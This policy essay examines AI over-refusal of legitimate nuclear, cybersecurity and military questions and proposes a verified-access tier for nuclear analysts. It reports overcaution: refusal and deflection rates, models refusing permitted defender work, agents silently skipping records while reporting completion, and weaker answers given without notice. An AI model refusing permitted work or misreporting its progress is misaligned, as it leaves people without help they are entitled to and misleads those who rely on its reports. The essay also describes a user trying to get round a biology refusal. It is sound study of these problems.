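*Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar et al., 2025) describes a one-day workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in May 2025, where 14 teams of nuclear engineers used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on fission and fusion problems. Its summary of the limitations covers missing data, paywalled literature, faulty code and wrong values, but not refusals. Teams that wanted input files for restricted simulation programs could not get working ones, probably because the models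 had seen few examples of such files.

This is only weak evidence that refusals are rare. One team wrote that it had "deliberately avoided asking about export-controlled or otherwise sensitive topics". An analyst who does the same never sees a refusal, so a count of refusals misses the help that analyst went without. Some answers were also too general to be useful. A model might give such an answer because it knows little about the subject or because its training made it cautious, and the workshop participants had no way to tell which.

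In an early trial of ChatGPT, nonproliferation specialists also found accuracy to be the main problem. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *ChatGPT* reports that the model readily identified fuel suppliers for a Russian reactor type and offered a plausible reactor design, but its answers tended to obscure uncertainty and include invented details.

### Students defending computers

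Researchers have measured the problem more directly in computer security. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate. The study covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

The models failed to help 291 times, or in 12.2% of cases. This figure includes flat refusals, polite deflections and answers too vague to act on, although *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) calls them all outright refusals. The rate was 19.5% for Claude, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama. By task, it ranged from 43.8% for system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them) to zero for log analysis (reading a system's records of its own activity), with malware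 analysis at 34.3%.

Requests containing any of 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload", failed 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the rate for other requests (11.2%). But these words explain only a small share of the failures. The overall failure rate of 12.2% implies that only about 120 requests contained one of the words, and that those requests accounted for about 37 of the 291 failures.

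Campbell and colleagues found something similar when they trained software to predict which requests would fail. Given a failed request and a successful one, software that used the meaning of the whole request ranked the failed one as riskier about 83% of the time. Software that used only the attack words and any claims of authorisation did so 57% of the time, not much better than guessing. The models therefore seem to respond to how closely a request resembles harmful material, and single words are only part of that resemblance. If nuclear questions work the same way, analysts will gain little by avoiding individual words such as "centrifuge".

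The counts are rough because software identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm unable to". Three of the researchers checked 200 answers. The software had marked 100 of them as refusals and the researchers counted 70, with disagreement on 40, which implies 35 false alarms and 5 misses. Because false alarms outnumbered misses, the team treats its published rates as upper limits, but this may be wrong. The sample was not representative, since the software had marked half of it as refusals, compared with 12.2% of the full set. If the team drew half the sample from marked answers and half from the rest, the full set would contain about 100 errors of each kind, and they would roughly cancel out.

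The researchers planned to compare each student group's refusal rate with its competition score but report no result. The study therefore shows how often models withheld help, but not whether refusals made anyone worse at defending a system. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, a brief on a 2026 press report, suggests that professionals have the same complaint about newer models, but it gives no figures.

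### Soldiers' questions

Refusal rates can be much higher when the subject is war. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 publicly available models on 221 questions. US Army veterans wrote the questions, aiming for ones that soldiers would commonly ask but a model would probably refuse. The results therefore show how models handle difficult questions, not how often they would refuse a soldier in everyday use. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and so benefits if ordinary models look unsuitable.

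| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight, from OpenAI) | 2.9% | 96.7% | 0.3% | 0% |

Every model received the same questions, so the differences come from the models and the filters around them. Turning on reasoning mode lowered the share of questions that xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast answered from 58.1% to 16.6%. The researchers attribute the blank replies to separate filters that run alongside the model.

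The team also had AI models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions. All 31 models answered a larger share of these than of the originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer rate rose from 38% to 69%, for example, and GPT-5.2's from 4% to 16%. Artificial questions can make a model look more helpful than it would be to the people who need it. This is another reason to be cautious about the artificial prompts in Anthropic's nuclear test.

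The study probably undercounts weak answers. Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and a second model judged only the replies that contained one. A vague reply without such a phrase counted as an answer.

### Does it help to explain why you are asking?

An analyst whose question is refused will want to explain who is asking and why. In the cyber competition, requests with such an explanation failed more often. Those containing phrases such as "blue team", the usual name for the defending side, failed 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the others. When a request also contained an attack word, the rate was 50%, though the published averages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

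Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when they asked for something aggressive. One wanted a program to try default passwords on every web application in a network, to train competitors. Campbell and colleagues therefore removed the claim of authorisation from requests and kept the technical content, and the failure rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the claim itself caused failures, but it is not conclusive, because models sometimes refuse a request once and answer it the next time, and the team does not report what happened when it repeated the original wording.

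*Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small 2025 experiment with a similar result. The experimenter asked each of four models, three times, to rewrite 100 harmful requests as safe ones. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" led Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave partial or degraded output, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task. The prompts contained the harmful requests themselves, so the experiment did not test ordinary research questions.

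Campbell and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A justification may signal that the request is sensitive, or the models may have learned that attackers often make false claims of authority. Both could apply to someone who writes "I work for the IAEA", which a model cannot verify. Analysts may therefore get more answers by leaving out their purpose, but this also removes the explanation a human reviewer would look for if the developer later examined the account.

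### What carries over to nuclear work

Like the students, nuclear analysts ask questions that resemble dangerous ones in meaning as well as vocabulary, and usually have no way to prove their purpose in a chat.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. The students often wanted commands or programs they could run immediately, and an attacker could use the same program unchanged. Analysts mostly want estimates and explanations, which should make their requests easier to approve. But developers may accept more false refusals on nuclear subjects because the worst outcome is much worse. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so neither the 12% from the competition nor the 95% from the military test is a sound estimate for arms control.

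The students were also under attack while they typed, and had little time to look elsewhere. An analyst who cannot get a separative work figure from a model can use a free calculator instead. The refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of how much refusals hamper analysts unless we also know what they were trying to do.

### The cost of a refusal, task by task

The estimates below are judgements, not measurements.

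| Task | If the model refuses | If it gives a weaker answer without notice |
|---|---|---|
| Convert a uranium stock into significant quantities | a minute with a calculator | the analyst can easily check the result |
| Translate a Persian report on inspections | hours, or a translator's fee | a lost qualification could change the meaning |
| Write code for a detector simulation | hours for a physicist, perhaps weeks for someone who cannot program | a test on a known case should expose the error |
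| Search 2,000 procurement records for links between companies | weeks of reading | a missed link looks like no link |

The last task is one for an agent, an AI system that works through many steps without a person approving each one. Even very low refusal rates matter here, although someone chatting with the same model might not see a refusal for months. Suppose each record has a 0.1% chance of triggering a refusal that ends the run. The agent's chance of getting through all 2,000 records is then 0.999^2000, or about 14%. At 0.01% per record, it is about 82%.

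A well-designed agent would note the refusal, skip the record and continue. It would lose few records, but probably important ones. If 40 of the 2,000 records concern centrifuge parts, and the model refuses four of those and no others, the agent loses 0.2% of all the records but 10% of the relevant ones. One of those four might have connected a front company to its owner. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent could fail silently in this way and still report that it has finished, although they did not test any agents.

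An analyst can limit the damage by having the agent list every record it did not process and then reading those records. This works only if the model refuses openly. If it instead summarises a sensitive invoice as "industrial equipment", the invoice counts as processed and does not appear on the list.

Unannounced weak answers are the hardest harm to measure because analysts lose no time and have no reason to complain. For example, if a system reroutes a question to a weaker model without telling the analyst, it could return a confident estimate of Iran's surviving centrifuges that rests on a bad assumption. Analysts can catch some of these answers by mixing in questions they have already answered. But a weak model may correctly answer questions simple enough to check quickly, such as how many significant quantities are in 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%.

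### Substitutes, and who lacks them

A refusal matters less if another developer's model will answer. Knight and colleagues calculated that an attacker who could pick the most compliant of the 26 models they tested for each adversarial prompt would reach an average risk score of 89, compared with 78 for the worst single model. Analysts can switch models too, and since most of the tested models refused few harmless prompts, someone with accounts at several companies should rarely be refused by all of them. This also weakens the case for a restriction that only one developer applies, if its competitors' models give the same information correctly.

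But many analysts cannot switch models freely. Government and laboratory staff may have to use approved software. An investigator with confidential shipping records may not be allowed to upload them to any outside service. A researcher who studies China's arsenal has good reason not to send questions to a Chinese company's servers. Switching also takes work, because an analyst who publishes estimates has to check a new model's reliability before depending on it.

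Analysts can run open-weight models on their own computers without sending their data elsewhere, but some of these models refuse many questions. In the military test, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 48.4% of the questions, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered 2.9%. The largest open-weight models also need expensive servers. A body the size of the IAEA can consider running a model on its own premises, but a two-person institute would probably have to use a smaller, less capable one.

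Analysts who can program need AI models least. The enrichment formulas take a few lines of code, and C4ADS used machine learning to search millions of trade records before chatbots were widely available. Regional specialists, journalists and investigators who read Korean or Persian but do not write software probably have the fewest alternatives. AI could also help them most, since they could then do calculations and searches for which they now depend on a colleague.

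### A test that would settle it

In a convincing study, analysts from all the groups that do this work would contribute real questions from recent projects, and an independent reviewer with a security clearance would confirm that each was suitable to answer. AI models should not write the questions, because the models in the military study answered artificial questions much more readily than real ones.

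The researchers would pair each task with an equally difficult one on a non-nuclear subject. A question about uranium feed and tails could be paired with one about separating a salt solution into two streams, and a search for centrifuge buyers with a search for timber importers. If a model solves the salt problem but gives only generalities about uranium, poor mathematics cannot be the reason. It might still lack nuclear knowledge, so the researchers would also need to test for that. *NuclearQAv2* (2026), a benchmark of competence in nuclear science, could be a starting point.

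Another version of each task would keep the nuclear subject and add the user's profession and purpose, to test whether saying "I am an arms control researcher" helps or hurts. Some tasks should also be written in several languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a successor to Scale's benchmark, is a model for this. Its 1,235 adversarial tasks allow comparisons between English and Korean and between American and Korean settings, and each is paired with a harmless task that uses similar keywords.

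The researchers would run every version several times on current models from different developers, through both the ordinary chat product and the interface for programmers, because a developer may filter the two differently. They would count three outcomes separately:

- **Refusals:** the model declines, or the reply is blank.
- **Degraded answers:** the model replies, but experts grade the answer clearly below its answer to the non-nuclear twin.
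- **Interrupted runs:** an agent stops early or skips documents. The researchers would also record whether it disclosed this.

The experts should not know which model wrote an answer or whether the user had stated a purpose. At least two should grade each answer independently, since specialists disagree about what makes a good breakout estimate. To test the agents, the researchers could seed a large set of documents with known facts and check which of them appear in the final report.

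The main practical difficulty would be the size of the test. If the true refusal rate were 5%, 200 tasks would measure it to within about 3 percentage points. Researchers would need 800 tasks to be that precise for each of the four groups. Adding a matching non-nuclear task for each and running every task three times on five models would produce 24,000 answers, which would take one expert 2,000 hours to grade at five minutes each. Software could pick out the obvious refusals, and experts could grade a random sample of the rest. A sample of 2,000 would take each grader about 170 hours, which a modest grant could cover.

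A few dozen analysts could also do some of the tasks with their usual tools and an AI model. Half would use a restricted model, and half would use one whose nuclear restrictions the developer had relaxed for the study. The difference in time and errors between the two groups would directly measure how much the restrictions hamper analysts, which no existing study does. Developers would have to cooperate, and they could reasonably insist on supervision.

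The published results should also include each model's risk score. If models were ranked only on over-refusal, one that answered every request, including requests for help with a bomb, would come first.

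## How would a trusted-access tier for nuclear analysts work?

A trusted-access tier relaxes a developer's restrictions only for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both offered such tiers for computer security and biology, so the designers of a nuclear tier would have working examples to copy.

A trusted-access tier can use the same model as the general release. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos, while Fable is more widely available but has restrictions that block or limit it in risky areas. The developer recognises verified users by their account, so it does not have to trust what they claim in the chat.

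### The cybersecurity programmes

According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cyber work because people can use the same skills to find weaknesses to repair or to exploit. Since 6 October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, on terms set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

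| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | organisations and individuals | organisations | organisations |
| Work unlocked | investigating intrusions, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | authorised simulated attacks, writing attack tools | authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Maximum users | no default limit | 75 | 25 |
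| Target for a decision | two days | two weeks, currently longer | none |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. Red Team applicants must also confirm that they run background checks on staff and control the devices they use, and supply evidence such as professional certificates or published research. Anthropic and the US government jointly review Specialized applicants.

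Some activities remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, physical damage, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval changes only the cyber restrictions, so a verified security engineer who asks about biological viruses gets the same treatment as anyone else.

Anthropic requires data retention in the programme so that it can monitor for misuse. The programme's terms do not give a retention period, but Anthropic's default for Mythos models is 30 days. Organisations that already have a data retention exemption for Claude Fable or Claude Mythos models can use every model in the programme with zero data retention, but only for internal work. This exception is a stopgap until Anthropic introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible customers keep their prompts and answers in cloud storage they control, with automated monitoring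 running on the data there.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges that involved planning and carrying out multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Without verified access, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

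The 46 blocks may be correct, because Defense Access is not meant for simulated attacks. But the test shows a middle level can let a project start and then stop it partway, which may waste more of a user's time than a refusal at the start. A developer that offered nuclear access should publish a similar test using analysts' tasks.

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. The company launched its trusted access for cybersecurity in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for users willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Adults, businesses and governments can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals for work such as malware analysis. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and is open only to organisations and a few individuals with exceptional access. OpenAI considers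 each applicant's identity, intended use and risk, and whether they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Users may not test systems without permission or pass their access on to customers. Approved customers who want zero data retention must arrange it separately.

Daybreak's reduced refusals are off by default, so a user has to turn them on for a request. A nuclear tier could work the same way. An analyst would then do most work under ordinary rules, and the developer would know which requests the analyst considered sensitive.

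Daybreak Blue also becomes less useful to researchers who can qualify only for that tier as OpenAI releases new models, a weakness that a nuclear tier should avoid. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only Red does so on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol.

### The biology programmes

OpenAI admits only organisations to its biology tier. It asks for proof of the applicant's identity and affiliation, and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*). Approved organisations can use OpenAI's main models only for the activities in their application, which may include vaccine development, public health and biosecurity. They must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. The terms do not set a period for keeping conversations.

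An older OpenAI scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard restrictions "can create high friction for some researchers". It has not publicly said anything similar about nuclear research, although an analyst might well describe the same problem.

In August 2026, Anthropic promised a route for vetted biologists, and it has since opened the Life Sciences Verification Program. The program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser restrictions on biology. The universal standards in Anthropic's usage policy still prohibit all users, including verified biologists, from biological and nuclear weapons work. Data from Mythos models is kept for 30 days by default here as well. Anthropic describes the interim exception for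 customers with zero retention as applying to the cyber programme and doesn't mention biologists.

None of these programmes covers nuclear work. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 names two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences, and OpenAI's pages describe programmes in the same two fields. Either company may have private arrangements with nuclear customers, as OpenAI has with US national laboratories, but an independent arms control institute has no comparable programme to apply to.

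### How Anthropic narrowed its biology filter

Developers can also reduce mistaken refusals without a tier. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. A classifier rerouted them to a less capable model (Claude Opus 5 by August), a switch Anthropic calls a "fallback". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives but judged this better than delaying the whole model by weeks or months. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the filter's breadth became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

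On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

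That figure shows that a developer can reroute far fewer questions without verifying any users. If the old filter rerouted 1,000 questions a day, the new one would reroute about 150. But the figure is weak evidence about how many of the original fallbacks were mistakes, or whether the new classifier misses more of the dangerous requests.

The improvement mostly helped people with ordinary questions, such as patients trying to understand laboratory results. Fable 5 still rerouted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use it for research or drug development. Better restrictions for all users removed much of the problem, but specialists whose work was still restricted needed a trusted-access tier.

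Nuclear analysts may gain more than biologists did from a more accurate filter for all users, because so much of their work consists of reading public sources and doing arithmetic with public figures. There is no reason to require proof of identity from someone calculating how many significant quantities are in 440.9 kg of uranium. Narrowing a nuclear filter would be harder in one respect, because Anthropic would need NNSA's help to learn which exceptions were safe.

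### Three levels, divided by task

The design proposed below gives every user the first level and verified users the second, and keeps the third off commercial services. The levels are divided by task because one analyst may need both a textbook formula and a search of confidential shipping records on the same day.

| Level | Who has it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Open | everyone | separative work, significant quantities, breakout estimates from published figures, treaty analysis, detector statistics, past smuggling cases, export categories, public lists of warning signs |
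| Verified | approved users | tracing companies through thousands of trade records, detailed analysis of suspected nuclear plants, running published warhead models unchanged through a detector simulation |
| Closed | nobody on a commercial service | detail on designing a weapon or making its parts more effective, engineering help with centrifuges, cover stories for smuggled goods |

A request belongs at the open level if one ordinary public page would fully answer it, which is the test proposed earlier for enrichment formulas. Policy analysis that draws on many public pages also belongs here, because it assesses a programme and gives no instructions for running one.

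The verified level covers work that a proliferator could use to avoid detection. A smuggler could run an investigator's company search on his own firms to see what it reveals, and a plant's operator could use an analysis of its roof, roads and power supply to learn what to hide. Verification makes it harder for such people to test their concealment with the same tools.

The second level would make misuse harder, but it would not stop smugglers completely. A smuggler could divide a list of 2,000 firms into fifty small searches and run them through ordinary accounts. The developer could look for such patterns, but it should not block small searches for everyone, because a journalist checking one suspicious company needs them.

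The third level should stay closed to all users, however thoroughly their identity is checked. A commercial developer cannot decide who may see Restricted Data, and the analysts described so far, apart from cleared staff at government laboratories, can do their work without weapon designs or centrifuge drawings. Keeping this material off the service also limits what anyone can gain by stealing a verified account.

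The developer would have to adjust the model as well as the classifier, because a model trained to refuse might still decline a question that the classifier had let through. Anthropic warns approved cyber users that they may encounter refusals and blocks even on permitted work. For the verified nuclear level, the developer could give the model different standing instructions or train it on examples of the permitted tasks. The developer would then have to check that the third level stayed closed.

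### One application

Suppose that Mara studies illicit nuclear trade at a research institute with five employees. If the developer copied Anthropic's procedure for cyber defenders, her application might go like this:

1. The institute's director applies once for the whole organisation, using its own email domain, and gives its registration number.
2. The director shows a passport and takes a selfie. An office badge would not do, because Anthropic does not accept employee cards as identification. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images.
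3. The application describes the institute's tasks, which are searching trade records and analysing suspected enrichment plants. It links to three published reports and to the public registry that lists the institute.
4. The developer checks that the names match and approves the institute, perhaps within the two days that Anthropic aims for with cyber defenders.
5. The director creates a separate workspace, adds Mara and one colleague, and gives each a hardware key. The other three employees keep ordinary accounts.

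The director's passport confirms who they are, but the institute's reports are better evidence of what it does. A new institute would have fewer reports, so its work would be harder to verify. Deciding which countries' researchers can apply is even harder.

### One working day

Mara starts in an ordinary account. She asks the model to translate a Persian article about inspections and to recalculate a breakout estimate under three assumptions about centrifuge output. The open level covers both tasks, and the developer treats them like any other conversation.

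At eleven Mara moves to the verified workspace, uploads 2,000 purchase records and asks an agent to group the buyers by shared directors and addresses. On an ordinary account, the first invoice for centrifuge parts might have ended the run. On this one, the classifier logs the invoice and lets the agent continue. If the verified level lowered the chance of a stop from 0.1% to 0.001% per record, the agent's chance of finishing would rise from about 14% to 98%. The agent returns 31 possible links and a list of six records it could not read. Mara reads those six herself and checks each link against the company registries.

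In the afternoon she uploads satellite images of a suspected plant and asks how many machines the main hall could hold. The model gives a range and the assumptions behind it. She then asks which imported component would be hardest for the operator to replace, and how a factory makes it. The model names the component but declines to explain how it is made. It tells her that manufacturing detail is closed to every user, so she does not waste an hour rewording the question. She only needs the length of the delay for her report, so she asks whether losing the supplier would delay the operator by months or years, and the model answers.

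The manufacturing question raises a flag. A reviewer at the developer reads the surrounding messages and the institute's description of its work, then closes the case. Mara might never hear about the review. She returns to her ordinary account to draft the report.

### Stolen accounts

A verified account would be worth stealing, and passwords give it little protection. A thief can copy the login page, send the analyst a link to the copy and collect whatever she types, including a six-digit code from her phone.

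A hardware key, a small device that holds a secret and uses it to sign a challenge from the website, protects against copied login pages. The signature is tied to the site's real address, so one made on a copied page won't work on the real one. Anthropic already requires this kind of phishing-resistant login for Red Team Access and will require it for Defense Access from 15 December 2026. Programs that connect to a model without a person logging in use an API key instead, and Defense Access will stop accepting long-lived keys on the same date. OpenAI goes further for its GPT-6 Cyber model, which programs can reach only from approved internet addresses. An institute could copy that rule, though it would inconvenience an analyst who worked from hotels during a negotiation.

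Neither measure helps if malware is already running on the analyst's computer, because it can wait until she logs in. Devices managed by the organisation reduce that risk, but a five-person institute may have nobody to manage them. Government hackers, who are more patient than ordinary thieves, may also target nuclear analysts.

Someone who took over Mara's account would get no weapon designs from it, since her access level doesn't include any. The thief might learn more from her uploaded records and past conversations, which could reveal the companies she suspects. The theft could also be expensive if the tier used terms like OpenAI's for biology, which make most customers cover third-party claims arising from misuse of their access credentials. A small institute could hardly accept such a clause for nuclear work.

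### Insiders

Insiders pass every identity check because they are who they say they are. In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch company that served a European enrichment consortium. The company knew who he was, and he still took centrifuge designs from there to Pakistan.

AI companies have begun to see a similar problem in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a case from May in which a user connected with a military research institute asked for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. When Claude refused, the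 user tried to get around the block and reach less restricted models.

The case shows that a genuine affiliation with an institute is not enough to establish what someone intends to do. The published account does not show that this person wanted a weapon. Anthropic stresses that vaccine work can use the same methods, and it withheld the scientists' names partly to protect legitimate research.

One response is to make the organisation share responsibility. OpenAI asks biology customers to confirm that they review who has access, have ways to report misconduct and name a person to watch for insider threats. A nuclear programme could ask the same of a university or a customs service. At Mara's institute, the director would probably be the one watching for insider threats and might also be the heaviest user.

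An institute that a government secretly controls is a greater risk, because the colleagues who should report misuse would be taking part in it. Background checks would not reveal the government's control, and requiring a long publication record would only delay the deception. The strict limit on the third level protects against such an institute better than any of the institute's internal controls.

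### When the purpose changes

An honest user can also move gradually from analysis to engineering. Mara might ask whether a shortage of a part would delay a plant, then why the part fails, and some weeks later how a better one could avoid the failure. Each question follows from the last, and no single message marks the change. According to Leong, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence described a similar danger in biology, where users rarely ask for a weapon outright and the risk comes from specialised help in small steps.

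A developer can compare recent use with the tasks the organisation described. It has to judge what is unusual by comparing users with other nuclear analysts, because all of them would look unusual next to the general public. The system would also have to allow for news, since many verified users might ask about a new enrichment plant on the day satellite images revealed it.

Human review is practical because the group is small. Suppose 400 verified analysts each have 500 nuclear conversations a year, for a total of 200,000. If the system flags 0.1% of them, reviewers have 200 cases a year. At 1%, they have about eight per working day. A developer could pay someone with nuclear expertise to read these, but could not do the same for all flagged conversations from the general public.

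The terms of access should describe tasks rather than name countries or projects. OpenAI restricts biology customers to the activities in their approved application, which is reasonable for a laboratory that plans its experiments a year ahead. But nuclear analysts often have to take up new subjects in response to the news. If their institute had to amend its application for each new site, they would either wait for approval or interpret the old description so loosely that it restricted very little.

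Some drift will remain hard to classify. A former centrifuge engineer who now writes about Iran may ask sharper technical questions than a colleague with a history degree, even though their purpose hasn't changed. The reviewer would have to ask what the answers are for. A polite message to the institute is a better first step than suspending the account or restricting it to older models, as Leong reports Anthropic did with suspicious accounts. Restricting the account is especially bad if nobody tells the analyst.

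### Logs that expose sources

Stored conversations help a developer catch misuse, but they can also endanger an analyst's sources. Mara's 2,000 files might include a shipping list from a port employee who would lose their job, or worse, if the buyer found out. A thief could copy the conversation, a court could order the company to produce it, or a reviewer could read it after it was wrongly flagged. Anthropic shared the findings of its September report with governments and other companies. That was sensible for suspected weapons work, but such sharing would worry an analyst whose account the company had misjudged.

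Short retention limits how much can leak at once. With a 30-day period, a break-in on 1 June would expose conversations from May but not from March. But short retention also makes drift harder to detect. If Mara's questions changed gradually over six months, a reviewer with 30 days of text would see only the last month of the change.

A developer could ease this conflict by deleting the text after 30 days and keeping a brief label for longer, such as "trade records, verified level, no flag". The labels would show any move from company searches towards engineering. They could still reveal, for example, that an institute had suddenly become busy just before a government announced sanctions.

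If customers kept the text in storage they control, as Anthropic plans for its cyber programme, it would stay off the developer's systems and automated monitoring could still run. A large university could probably manage this. Mara's institute would have to pay someone to run the storage, and if that person made a mistake, the source would be no safer than before.

She can also replace names with codes before uploading. That works well for finding which companies share an address. It fails when the task is to recognise that three spellings of a Pakistani name belong to one man, because the model needs the original spellings. For the most sensitive material, she should use a smaller model on her own computer rather than any outside service. The IAEA would have to be more careful still, since its inspectors hold information that states gave it in confidence.

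### Waiting for approval

Analysts often have to work quickly. An IAEA report may appear a week before the Board of Governors meets, and a journalist may want an estimate the same afternoon. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which would be tolerable. It aims for two weeks on Red Team Access but warned in October 2026 that high demand was slowing reviews. A two-week review that began when the IAEA report came out would end after the Board met.

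Institutes can avoid most of this delay by applying before they need access. In Anthropic's cyber programme, an approved organisation can add people without a new application, and applicants for a higher level receive the lower one during the review if they qualify for it. A nuclear programme should copy both rules. It should also keep government agencies out of routine decisions on the verified level. Anthropic involves the US government only for its most dangerous cyber tier. The nuclear equivalent would be the closed level, which nobody could apply for.

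Rejected applicants also need a quick remedy. Anthropic lets unsuccessful cyber applicants reapply after seven days, which helps an institute that forgot a document but not one that the developer misunderstood. Someone with some knowledge of the field would have to read the second application.

An analyst who has prepared well could still lose access suddenly. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw cyber access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An access programme for nuclear analysts would need a similar power, because a stolen account has to be shut within minutes. The developer could return the account to the open level while it investigated, and promise that a person would reply within one working day. Mara could still translate and calculate during that time, but she would have to stop searching the trade records, possibly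 on the day before the meeting.

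## Who should be admitted to such a tier?

Mara would be an easy applicant to approve, because her institute has a registration number, its own email domain and published reports. Many people who do similar work lack some of these. Four more invented applicants, all honest, show how much depends on the test a developer chooses:

- Ellen, an American at a Washington think tank, estimates Iran's enrichment capacity. She has published for ten years and has never held a security clearance.
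- Bilal, a Pakistani citizen, is writing a doctorate in Sweden on detectors for verifying warheads. He has presented two conference papers.
- Dana, an American freelancer, analyses satellite images of suspected nuclear sites. Newspapers and institutes buy her work and usually publish it under their own names.
- Julio, an Argentine living in Vienna, inspected enrichment plants for the IAEA for twenty years. He is retired and helps journalists understand the agency's reports.

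| Test | Ellen | Bilal | Dana | Julio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US security clearance | no | no | no | no |
| Employer | yes | if his university applies | no | no |
| Publication record | yes | doubtful | doubtful | no |
| Sponsorship by an institute | yes | yes | probably | probably |
| US nationality | yes | no | yes | no |
| Purpose of each project | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A security clearance is a government's judgement that it can trust a person with secrets. Americans can't apply for one on their own, because an agency or contractor has to sponsor them for a job that requires it. Requiring a clearance would therefore mostly admit staff of government laboratories and contractors, who may already have AI tools on classified systems. It would also favour people who have agreed to let officials review their writing before publication, a condition that an independent analyst may have good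 reason to avoid.

OpenAI admits only organisations to its biology programme, probably because an employer can supervise its staff and answer for them. The same rule would exclude Dana and Julio for reasons unrelated to their honesty. Dana could satisfy it by registering a one-person company, but the developer would learn nothing new about her.

Publications are better evidence of what somebody does. Ten years of reports that other specialists cite are hard to fake, though a list of plausible papers is now easy to generate. However, Julio's best work is in confidential inspection reports, and Bilal may need the tools to write the papers that would qualify him for access.

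Sponsorship means that someone else vouches for the applicant. Bilal's supervisor could do this, as could a newspaper that buys Dana's images. The IAEA could confirm Julio's service but might not want to vouch for what he does now. To encourage sponsors to be careful, a developer could bar them from sponsoring again if someone they vouched for misuses the tier. The test still favours people with good connections. It also works much less well if the sponsor has to be a government, because Bilal would then need a foreign ministry's support to study a subject on which that ministry has a negotiating position.

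Nationality is easy to write into a rule but a poor guide to what a person will do. A reviewer has some reason for caution about Bilal, because Pakistan has nuclear weapons, has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has a long record of illicit procurement, but his nationality doesn't show whether he is involved in any of this. Excluding him would also hinder disarmament, because both sides of a warhead treaty would need specialists who trust the equipment. A rule admitting citizens of allied countries would not settle his case either, since the United States designated Pakistan a major non-NATO ally in 2004.

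A test of purpose is the only test in the table that all four would clearly pass. It is also the slowest, because somebody who understands the subject has to read each description, and Dana might have a new client every week. A developer could approve a type of task for a year instead of approving each project, but it would then know less about what she was doing.

It seems fairest to ask applicants for both a sponsor and a description of their work. The sponsor provides evidence that the applicant is a real analyst, and the description shows the developer what to expect from the account.

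### Permits to read nuclear secrets

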